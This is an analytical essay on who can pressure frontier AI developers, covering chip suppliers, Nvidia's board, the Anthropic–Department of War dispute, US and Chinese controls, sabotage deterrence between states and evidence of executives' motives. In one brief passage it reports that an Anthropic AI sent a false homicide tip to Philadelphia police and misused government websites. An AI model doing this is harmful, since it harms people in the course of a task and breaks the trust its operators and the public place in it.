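Cloud companies depend on suppliers of their own. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses those machines to make chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. The research firm TrendForce estimated that TSMC had about 70% of the contract chipmaking market in 2025. AI chips also need stacks of very fast memory, which come almost entirely from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. SK Hynix had more than half of that market in 2025. Nvidia sells most of the finished AI chips, although Google and Amazon design their own. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Nvidia's chips provided over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity.

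ASML cannot currently be replaced, but it would struggle to put pressure on any one developer. It sells machines to chipmakers. If it stopped, they would keep using the machines they already have, and any chip shortage would eventually affect every developer. ASML does withhold its most advanced machines from China, because governments require it to.

TSMC is almost as hard to replace and a little closer to the developers. It could hurt Anthropic by refusing to make Google's chips, for example, but that would hurt Google more and lose TSMC an important customer. TSMC couldn't easily single out a developer that rents Nvidia chips from a cloud company, because those chips look the same as everybody else's when they leave the factory. The memory makers would also find it hard to single out a developer, and each has two competitors that would like its business, though in a shortage they might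 be slow to deliver.

Nvidia knows its buyers and could fill a developer's orders last, which would be easier to defend to competition regulators than an open refusal. Anthropic could then shift work to Google's and Amazon's chips, but a company whose software runs only on Nvidia's chips would have to find a cloud company willing to rent it some. So the companies that are hardest to replace are poorly placed to punish a single developer. The cloud companies are best placed to do so, since they know whose models are running on which machines.

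### Jensen Huang's resignation and return

Nvidia's board has the formal authority to choose its chief executive. In November 2026 Jensen Huang, who co-founded the company and had led it for more than thirty years, resigned after reports about his personal conduct, including a relationship with someone suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. The board reinstated him on 23 November, less than two weeks later. According to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026), the directors cited input from the US government when they said his return posed no national security risk. Huang disputes that the person is a Chinese asset. Newsweek reported that a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or Nvidia.

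Trump's claim to have brought Huang back is weak evidence that he did, since presidents like to take credit for popular outcomes. To apply Barry's test, we would need to know whether the directors would have reinstated Huang anyway. Useful records would show what officials told the board, whether they did so before it decided, and whether anyone in government had pressed for the resignation.

Judging by the board's own explanation, Nvidia's directors thought they needed the government's view, or at least needed to be able to cite it, before deciding who should run the company. They had good reason to care, because Nvidia needs export licences for some of its sales, and senators questioned Huang on 3 December about the smuggling of its chips. If the directors are this attentive to the government, it can use Nvidia to put pressure on every developer that buys the company's chips. There is no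 public evidence that officials used the episode to influence which developers get chips, but they would not have needed to name a developer for Nvidia to understand what they wanted.

### Bostrom's proposal for worldwide ownership

One way to reduce the influence that a few suppliers, founders and officials have over AI is to let far more people own the companies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes in a working paper, *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, that one or more companies build AGI while people, charities, investment funds and governments all over the world buy shares in them. In his example with a single American company, foreign governments and citizens could buy shares up to some high limit, such as 20% for any one country. The host government could block dangerous products and halt the development of more advanced models. But it would promise not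 to nationalise the company or force foreign owners to sell, and the company might spread its data centres across several countries to make seizure harder.

Bostrom gives three reasons for having a widely owned company develop AGI. Property rights are old and well-tested, so they may hold up better under the pressure of an AGI project than a newly invented institution would. Wide ownership gives powerful people a personal interest in respecting the company's rights, and gives rival countries a share in its success, which may make them less eager to race. And the arrangement could be put in place soon, because it resembles the present one.

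He also argues that it would be fairer than an American government project. He compares them by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Share ownership around the world has a Gini coefficient of about 0.90 to 0.92. A project that belonged equally to all Americans and nobody else would score about 0.96, because Americans are 4.2% of the world's population.

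One objection is that shareholders without votes control nothing. Bostrom partly anticipates this, writing that votes as well as profits should ideally be widely distributed. But his illustration includes founder shares with 1,000 votes each and ordinary shares with one. Founders with 1% of the stock would then have 91% of the votes, and founders with 0.1% would have about half.

Anthropic is a useful test because it now has many of the features Bostrom wants, including a public listing, foreign sovereign funds and a charter that names a public purpose. Even if its Class A votes were spread as widely as share ownership is worldwide, seven founders would still control 50.1% of the general vote, and the Gini coefficient for votes would be about 0.95 to 0.96. That is almost the same as Bostrom's figure for the nationalised project, so the advantage he calculates for profits disappears when we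 measure votes.

Some of his argument still holds. Even without a vote, a Singaporean fund with a valuable stake in Anthropic has a reason to oppose the company's seizure, and it can benefit from dividends. Non-voting owners can also sell their shares or complain to governments that have the power to intervene. But their protection consists of courts and contracts, so it depends on the controllers' willingness to obey them.

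Bostrom's reasoning also implies a drawback to wide ownership. He expects shareholders to defend the company against a government takeover, but they would also lose money if a government halted a dangerous training run. Once millions of pensions include the company's stock, politicians may find a halt harder to order. Giving those shareholders votes might help if they cared about safety as well as returns, but the founders who hold the votes now would have to give them up. A proposal designed to suit people already in power gives the founders little reason to do so.

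## What governments can compel, buy and block

Bostrom's plan relies on a host government that can halt a company's most dangerous work but promises never to seize the company. Congress has not given American officials a general power to halt that work, but they have an enormous budget, the ordinary courts, the armed forces and control over chip exports. China's leaders have all of these, as well as a system for approving AI products.

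| Lever | Who holds it in the United States | Who can check them | Who holds it in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing | Department of War and other agencies | Federal courts; Congress, through the budget | The army, ministries and state-owned companies |
| Release controls | No office by law; the White House makes requests | Companies, by refusing | Cyberspace Administration of China |
| Export controls | Bureau of Industry and Security, in the Commerce Department | Mainly Congress | Ministry of Commerce |
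| Ordinary law | Justice Department, Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general | Courts | State Administration for Market Regulation, among others |
| Force | The president, through the armed forces and intelligence agencies | Congress and courts, often too late | Central Military Commission and Ministry of State Security |

In China, the Communist Party's leaders can overrule any of these bodies, and no court or legislature can overrule the party's leaders. The table has no column for checks in China because every row would be the same.

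### Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, agreed to pay Anthropic up to $200 million over two years. That autumn the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Department's AI platform. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Department told Anthropic to drop every restriction on how it used Claude and to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

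Both sides had serious arguments. Amodei told Emil Michael, the Department's chief negotiator, that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably. He also thought AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The Department held that the government, not its suppliers, decides how to fight within the law. The practical worry, as Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, is that a military that depends on a model can't be sure of it if the seller reserves control over some lawful uses.

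On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats Claude as too dangerous to use and the second treats it as essential.

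Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments that relied on it six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred any company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced that it would supply the military's classified networks instead.

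The Department completed the paperwork on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They never signed it, and Anthropic sued on 9 March.

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the Department had used two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair hearing and gone beyond what military procurement law allowed. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. The government did not dispute Anthropic's evidence that it can't reach a model once the Department has installed it. The government eventually conceded that Claude was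 no riskier than other AI models and relied instead on its distrust of the company.

The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which hears challenges under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. In April the judges declined to suspend the designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes them weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing military procurement during a war. On 25 September they upheld the designation two to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought Claude could be unreliable in operations because of its restrictions and the unresolved dispute. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a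 contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

Lin's ruling remained in effect, so Anthropic has won one case and lost the other. The Department can keep Claude out of its own sensitive systems, but it can't make the rest of the government drop Claude or bar its contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case it lost. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would agree. Morse based this prediction on the full court's reversal of rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

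The Department moved away from Anthropic's models without waiting for the courts. In September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of its classified work had moved to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). By early October the Department had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, said the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Sankar was well placed to know, because Palantir runs the military system that had relied most visibly on Claude, but he also had a reason to please the Pentagon, which is a Palantir customer.

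### How little each side could force on the other

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. As evidence, Michael cited a December meeting where, he said, Anthropic's leaders suggested the Department could call them in real time to ask for an exception. But Anthropic couldn't see what the Department asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the two restrictions. It could only refuse to sign a contract, or sue if the Department broke one.

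That refusal could disrupt the Department only until it found another supplier. Replacing Claude took a little over seven months, during a war, but several companies were willing to sell a comparable model. Michael later called relying on one model a mistake. The next developer that objects to a military use will have less bargaining power than Anthropic did, because the Department will already have substitutes.

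The contract gave the Department little leverage, because it was worth at most $100 million a year, about half a day's revenue for Anthropic at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. Hegseth's ban on military contractors dealing with Anthropic was a far greater threat. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the military, and they also rent Anthropic most of its computers. If they had obeyed the ban literally, a dispute over two clauses could have left Anthropic without the computing power to run its models. Lin found that Hegseth had no authority to order the ban. If no court had been willing to say so quickly, the Department, as a buyer, would have had something close to the power to shut Anthropic down.

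OpenAI's deal with the Department makes the Department's motives harder to judge. NPR's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that OpenAI had sought similar protections and later had to amend its agreement. Altman said the rushed deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". According to Scientific American, the amendment added the limits on surveillance that Anthropic had wanted. If the Department gave OpenAI roughly what it had punished Anthropic for requesting, it probably cared more about Anthropic's public defiance than about the restrictions, as Lin concluded. But the contracts might differ on who decides whether a use breaks the rules, which the Department could reasonably care about.

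The government was also less united than Trump's order implied. News reports in April, which Lin cited, described the National Security Agency and NASA starting to use Mythos, a new Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. An agency that badly wants a model can evidently get it despite a dispute between its own government and the seller. White House officials also met Amodei that month to discuss working together on the model.

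China's government is also a large customer, but it relies less on buying to control developers because it has stronger means. A 2017 law requires organisations and citizens to cooperate with national intelligence work. A Chinese company that refused a request from the army could complain to officials in private, but a judge would be unlikely to declare the defence minister's orders unlawful. Officials also influence what developers buy. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop ordering one of Nvidia's chips. That made the companies more dependent on Chinese chipmakers, as the government wanted, even though Nvidia's chips were generally better.

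### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

American officials have mostly asked developers to be careful and seldom ordered them to be. In June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 customer by customer. On 29 September Trump signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House with six executives: Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang and Elon Musk.

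The companies promised four steps, including internal controls, an independent auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a committee of each company's board to study the auditor's findings (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). These measures are sensible, and better information would help boards that now rely on their executives' account of a model. But Anthropic and OpenAI already had board-level safety committees.

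Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* states that it is not legally enforceable. None of the reported steps requires a company to delay training, restrict internal use or ask permission before a release. A company could receive a damning audit, show it to the board and continue as before. Amazon, which publishes the open-weight model Ergo, didn't sign, and neither did any Chinese developer. The accord might still have some legal effect, because a company that advertised its audits and then skipped them could face a claim that it had deceived customers or investors.

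Trump also suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". Three weeks later, *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that the companies were creating a national structure to govern themselves and potentially each other, outside formal government monitoring. They were working on different versions, so it was not yet a single body with rules, inspectors and penalties. Even a well-designed body would have trouble disciplining its largest members, because they pay for it and can leave.

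The administration still makes some demands of the companies. After Anthropic disclosed in October that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police and misused government websites, the White House's Super Intelligence Force responded that companies must report such incidents and repair any harm, and that the process "is not optional". How binding this is depends on what officials could do to a company that stayed silent. After the spring's events, executives may prefer to comply rather than test it.

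Congress could replace these requests with law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three main proposals as of 4 December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it evaluate models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the government block a particular dangerous model, but it contains no binding safety standards for developers in general to meet.
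- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties in ways nobody intended. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

A rule that applied only at release would miss much of the danger, since the models behind the Hugging Face hack were unreleased. The SAFE AI Act's great advantage is that its evaluators would work inside companies, where they could see such models. Its weakness is that most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. Even if it passed in January 2027, they would begin in mid-2028, and the leading developers release major models every few months.

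Passing a law would also be politically difficult. Any bill that has not passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The new Democratic majority may be willing to pass one, but Trump could veto it, and VandeHei and Allen write that he has no interest in new regulations.

### Who decides in China

In China, party bodies set policy and state bodies carry it out. On most AI questions, a party commission is the highest authority below Xi Jinping and the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top leadership. Xi chairs the commission for cyberspace. Its staff office is also the Cyberspace Administration of China, a government regulator, so the same officials act for the party and the state. The National Development and Reform Commission plans the economy and reviews sensitive foreign investments. The Ministry of Industry and Information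 Technology oversees the technology industry, and the Ministry of Commerce controls exports.

Since August 2023, companies have needed clearance from the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. Companies assess the service's security and file details of its algorithm, and officials test how it responds to forbidden subjects. The agency can block a release, and American officials have no comparable power. But the rules exempt organisations that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in China, so a Chinese developer can train a dangerous model and use it internally without this clearance. Regulators designed the system mainly to control what people read, and it suits the risks of chatbots better than those of AI systems that do research.

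China's government extended its reach over AI in 2026. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force from 1 January, committed it to monitoring AI's risks and strengthening safety supervision. In July, *AI's new gatekeepers* (Li, 2026) described the United States and China as tightening their grip on frontier models and wanting a say in when developers release them, who gets access and which capabilities stay restricted. Any such control in China did not amount to a ban on open weights, since Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in October.

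Controls on people may matter more. Manus, a company that makes AI agents, had moved from China to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. The Financial Times reported in March 2026 that the Chinese authorities had barred two of its founders from leaving the country during a review of the sale. In April, China's National Development and Reform Commission prohibited the acquisition and told the companies to undo it. Researchers at other Chinese developers could conclude that the government might stop them from leaving too. Much of employees' power over an employer comes from their ability to leave, as it did at OpenAI in 2023, and a government that can keep researchers in the country takes part of that power away.

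We can't tell from these powers how often party leaders intervene in a particular model. They want China to lead in AI, and a regulator who held up its best developers would have to explain the delay to them. Liang Wenfeng probably has a lot of freedom at DeepSeek as long as his aims match the party's. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, he has real authority and the party has formal authority, which it can use at any time.

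### Blocking chips

The US government has more power to slow Chinese developers than American ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, decides which chips need an export licence, in consultation with the departments of State, War and Energy. Courts have little power to check these decisions, because Congress exempted most of them from the usual judicial review of agencies. The president can loosen the controls as quickly as he can tighten them. In December 2025, Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds.

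For years these controls had a large gap. A Chinese developer that could not import Nvidia's best chips could rent them in a data centre in, say, Malaysia and use them over the internet. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that advanced chips now need a licence to go into data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule works through the data centre's owner, who needs American permission for the chips and would risk losing future supplies by ignoring the rule.

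Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each new Kimi model still arrived three months behind the best closed models, as the current one did by Raschka's measure, Moonshot would be about nine months behind just before each release on a six-month schedule, and about fifteen months behind on a yearly one. The effect could be larger, because less compute would probably also make each model weaker.

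It could also be smaller. "Entirely" is a strong condition, because officials may grant some licences, smugglers may bring in some chips, and Huawei and other Chinese companies make their own. Moonshot's forecast of harm to itself also deserves some suspicion, since it might help persuade officials in Washington that the rule goes too far or officials in Beijing that the company needs help. In early December, Congress was considering even stricter controls.

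China's strongest response to American export controls is to withhold minerals. China refines most of the world's rare earths, which are needed for chipmaking equipment and many weapons. In October 2025 its Ministry of Commerce announced sweeping licence requirements for exporting them. Within weeks, China and the United States agreed to suspend those requirements and a new American export rule for a year. This was a successful threat in Bachrach and Baratz's sense, because China changed American policy without having to cut off the supply. The United States can still delay China's models, but it has to consider how China could disrupt the factories that make America's chips.

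### Ordinary law

Some of the laws that already bind developers have little to do with AI. For example, if the leading companies agreed to slow down, someone could accuse them of breaking competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could promise not to sue, but private plaintiffs still could. An industry body that wanted to do more than share safety practices would therefore need help from Congress or skilled legal advice.

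State attorneys general can enforce state laws against AI developers, as OpenAI found during its restructuring. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for a company like Anthropic, which earns that much in about eight minutes, so the law is useful for the information it produces and the embarrassment that breaking it would cause.

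Chinese regulators can do much more with ordinary law because companies have little protection from its selective use. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, publicly criticised China's financial regulators. Days later, the authorities stopped a share sale that was about to raise some $37 billion for Ant Group, the payments company he controlled. The market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan the following April, and Ma later gave up control of Ant. By contrast, Anthropic fought the Pentagon in court and held a record share sale less than nine months after Hegseth's designation. Most Chinese founders probably remember what happened to Ma, so officials may seldom need to threaten them.

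### What Britain, the EU and other states can affect

Most other governments have some power over access to their markets or over something developers need. Britain's AI Security Institute has some of the best testers in the world, but it can examine unreleased models only because their developers let it. The European Union has binding rules for general-purpose models, and since August 2026 its AI Office has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and take a model off the European market. An American company could respond by keeping the model out of Europe while using it at home. The Netherlands can refuse export licences for ASML's machines, and Taiwan and South Korea have similar authority over chips and memory, although all three depend on the United States for their security. Gulf states can offer money, land and electricity. Together, these governments could slow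 the supply of hardware to all developers, but none of them can stop an American company from running experiments on the computers it already has.

### Sabotage between states

A government that can't buy, license or block a rival's AI project might attack it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) claims that the risk of attack already deters states from seeking dominance. It calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that restrained nuclear powers. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety wrote the paper with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

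The argument starts with a state that sees its rival approaching superintelligence. The rival may be able to dominate everyone else if it keeps control of the system, and everyone may die if it loses control. To the threatened state, sabotage looks better than either outcome. It could begin with spying, move on to covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and finally attack power plants or bomb data centres. Large data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage. The rival foresees this, so it holds back or negotiates.

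We can write the threatened state's choice as a simple inequality. It should sabotage the project if

*p* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that the project will soon lead to domination or disaster, *L* is how much the state would then lose, and *C* is the expected cost of an attack, including retaliation. If *L* is 100 and *C* is 10, the state should attack once *p* exceeds 10%.

The main objection, made in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025), is that nobody outside the project knows *p*. A state that can't tell 5% from 20% may bomb a harmless project or ignore a dangerous one. Nuclear deterrence is easier in this respect because satellites can detect a missile launch. An important advance in AI might be a better training method that a few people discover in an existing building, and outsiders have often never used the strongest models.

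As a partial answer, Hendrycks and his colleagues suggest that states could agree on inspections and watch for AI that carries out AI research by itself, which is a more definite sign than "superintelligence". Developers sometimes announce how close they are, as Anthropic did when it warned investors that it might soon reach its own threshold for AI-driven progress. No foreign attack on its data centres is publicly known to have followed. Perhaps rivals thought the threshold was too low to matter, or perhaps they are already sabotaging training runs in ways that look like ordinary faults. Outsiders can't tell, and this uncertainty is also a problem for deterrence by secret sabotage, because a threat works only if the other side understands what it must stop doing.

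The threat of attack could still make leaders more careful, but it is a poor substitute for an agreement because it also gives a state reason to hide its work or rush to finish before anyone notices.

### Whether governments will take control of AGI

Governments might also seize or direct the developers within their own borders. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He argued that no government would let a start-up control a technology that could decide wars. American officials took control of nuclear technology long before it had much commercial use, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made it a government monopoly.

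A government could take control of an AI developer gradually, without nationalising it at first. Officials could ask for regular briefings, then for a place at the developer's safety meetings, and then for a say over who works on its models. The developer would know that they could use export rules, secrecy orders or the Defense Production Act against it. Each request would be easier to grant than to fight, and the public would see no single moment when the government took over. OpenAI's customer-by-customer release in June was a step of this kind.

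Openly seizing an AI company would be harder. In 1952 President Truman seized steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. Lin cited that case in her ruling. But Congress could give a president that authority, and in an emergency a president might act without it and defend the decision afterward.

The best argument for government control is that fewer groups would have access to the most dangerous systems. If five companies each have an independent 5% chance of making a catastrophic mistake, the chance that at least one of them does is about 23%, compared with 5% for a single project with the same odds. A government could also guard the weights better than most companies, wait longer without worrying about customers, and negotiate limits with China, as the United States and the Soviet Union did to slow the spread of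 nuclear weapons.

But the 5% might not stay the same. A national project could treat China's progress as a military emergency and take risks that a company's lawyers would refuse. It would also end the competition between developers that now limits what any one of them can do. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024) concludes, with a lot of uncertainty, that merging the West's projects would probably be a bad idea, chiefly because it would concentrate power.

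The Anthropic dispute illustrates this danger. The Department objected to a promise not to use Claude for the mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human control. Anthropic could refuse because it was a private company with other customers and a court to protect it. The managers of a government laboratory would have none of these advantages, and a president could dismiss them. Anyone who wants governments to control AGI needs to explain who could refuse such demands.

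Sceptics reply that officials lack the knowledge or the will to take control in time, and there is good evidence for both claims. Michael's memorandum warned that Claude could degrade as Anthropic fed it new data, though an installed model doesn't change by itself. One official told Vincent that Claude at home did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. As for will, Trump responded to growing public alarm with an accord under which the companies police themselves.

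However, officials have been quite willing to act when they felt that a company had defied them. They tried to cut Anthropic off from thousands of customers within days, and they have since restricted chips in data centres around the world. They are also learning more about AI, since agencies have used Mythos and seen what it can do. A government that has been slow to regulate AI may move faster to take control of it after a frightening cyberattack or a Chinese breakthrough.

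If the government rushed to take over an AI company and put people in charge who don't understand the technology, less might change than it appears. The new managers would have to ask the company's engineers which models were safe and what to train next, and would have little choice but to accept the answers. Much of the real authority over AGI would stay with the people who had built it, even though Washington would formally be in charge.

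## Telling motives from incentives

How people use power over AI depends on what they want, what their situation rewards and what they believe. A motive is what a person or group wants, while an incentive is what their situation rewards or punishes, regardless of what they want. A stated aim is what someone claims to be trying to achieve, and it may match their motive, their incentive, both or neither.

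The difference between motives and incentives matters because it affects whether a new leader would decide differently. If a chief executive rushes out models because he wants to be famous, a more modest successor might slow down. But if he is rushing to pay for $70 billion of computing over the next year, his successor will still have to pay for it.

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 fits several motives. In an interview soon afterwards (*Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*), Altman said he wanted society to start adjusting "where the stakes are still relatively low", instead of meeting the technology all at once a few years later. That is a respectable reason, but an executive who mainly wanted to beat his rivals, or who wanted investors' money, fame, or the data from millions of conversations, would also have released ChatGPT. Altman may have wanted all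 of these.

All of these motives predict the release, so to tell them apart we need a case where they predict different decisions. If Altman wanted to give society time, he should have become slower to release models as the stakes rose, even when a rival stood to gain. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 fits that motive, but the company also had a financial reason to avoid another security incident.

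Incentives can push a release forward even when nobody in charge is reckless. In February 2025, according to Bloomberg Businessweek, senior members of Anthropic's safety team worried that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could help someone make bioweapons without the right safeguards. The release was days away, and competitors were rushing to release their own models. However much Amodei cared about safety, each extra week of testing would have given those competitors an advantage.

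Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes another incentive, which arises because a company can't pay for more damage than its assets will cover. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion might cause an accident that does $10 trillion of damage. A delay would cost it $20 billion and make the accident one percentage point less likely. On average, the delay saves the world $100 billion but saves the developer only $10 billion, so an executive who considered only the company's finances would not delay. Trout also points to overconfident founders, whose problem is a mistaken belief. A founder who sincerely wants safety and faces no commercial pressure may still take a terrible risk if they put the chance of disaster at 0.1% when it is really 5%.

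### Evidence that is hard to fake

Public statements are the weakest evidence of motives because they are easy to make and the speaker knows who is listening. On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, and within nine hours Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, had publicly agreed. But Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, notes that the midterm elections were 51 days away and that voluntary restraint may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. A cynical executive would therefore have posted the same message as a sincere one. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya was cynical, writing that Amodei's case would "concentrate enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic". Musk also had a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Amodei. Berkowitz notes in *Anthropic, OpenAI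 CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026) that Anthropic rents Musk's data centres.

A company's lobbying is a useful check on its statements. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* recounts that OpenAI lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI also backed an Illinois bill that would have protected it from liability for serious harm if it published safety reports and had not acted recklessly or intentionally. In August 2026 OpenAI endorsed California's law on frontier AI, but the law was already in force, so the endorsement added nothing to the company's obligations. OpenAI also asked for the law to cover the monitoring of models during development, which would add to them.

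Private messages are better evidence because their writers usually didn't expect the public to read them. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI produced a large collection of these messages. He had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, and accused Altman and Brockman of turning to moneymaking without his knowledge. Ruwitch (2026) reports that Musk wanted up to $150 billion returned to the non-profit, both men dismissed and the for-profit company dismantled. On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury found, after two hours, that he had sued too late. The judge adopted the finding and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The court never decided whether his accusations were true, so the outcome isn't evidence of anyone's motives.

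The documents are more helpful. In a 2017 entry in his work journals, Brockman asked himself what would get him to $1 billion. That September, Sutskever emailed Altman that he and Brockman didn't understand why the chief executive title mattered so much to Altman, because "your stated reasons have changed". Outsiders shouldn't be too confident about Altman's motives when two people who worked closely with him were unsure of them.

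Musk's motives were also questioned. OpenAI's lawyers argued that he had sued to slow down a rival, though The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* notes that he denied it. SFist (2026) describes texts that give the lawyers' argument some support, in which he and Zuckerberg were "apparently conspiring" against OpenAI, a competitor to both. He could have wanted both to punish a broken promise and to hurt a competitor.

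But lawyers choose which messages to show a jury, and a diary can record a passing mood. Brockman's entry is good evidence that in 2017 he wanted to be rich, but not that money was all he wanted. Such evidence may also become scarcer, because executives who followed the trial have reason to write less down.

Financial holdings are harder to fake, since the law requires executives of listed companies to report them and punishes false reports, but they are direct evidence only of incentives. At the $83 price in Anthropic's share sale, each founder's roughly 240 million shares were worth about $20 billion. A scandal that cut the price by a tenth would cost each founder $2 billion on paper, but only $400 million of that would come from the 20% they have not pledged to give away. These figures don't show how much any of the founders cares about money. Having no stake doesn't make someone disinterested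 either. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, but people also run companies for power, out of curiosity or for a place in history.

The best evidence is a costly choice that someone with a different motive would not have made. Suppose that a delay costs a company *c*, that looking responsible is worth *b* to it, and that a leader who really cares about safety places an additional value *v* on the delay itself. A cynical leader will delay if *b* > *c*, and a sincere one if *b* + *v* > *c*. The delay therefore distinguishes between them only if

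*b* < *c* < *b* + *v*

If the delay costs $8 billion, *v* is $7 billion and looking responsible is worth $10 billion, both leaders will delay. If looking responsible is worth $3 billion, only the sincere leader will delay.

In September 2026, AI companies had much to gain from looking responsible. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favour themselves. Both companies then did some of what he had asked. OpenAI shelved a finished model, and Anthropic disclosed in November that it had delayed training. Altman also said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, although it could still do so later.

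Slowing down had also become riskier for the companies. Austin reports that Trump threatened them with the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow AI development. A company that delayed a model despite that threat gave stronger evidence of sincerity than it would have if there had been no threat. But these delays were short enough that an insincere company could have accepted them too.

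Employees can make larger sacrifices in proportion to what they have. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry in September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Giving up a well-paid career is strong evidence that he believed this, though he could still be wrong.

### What the leaders say they want

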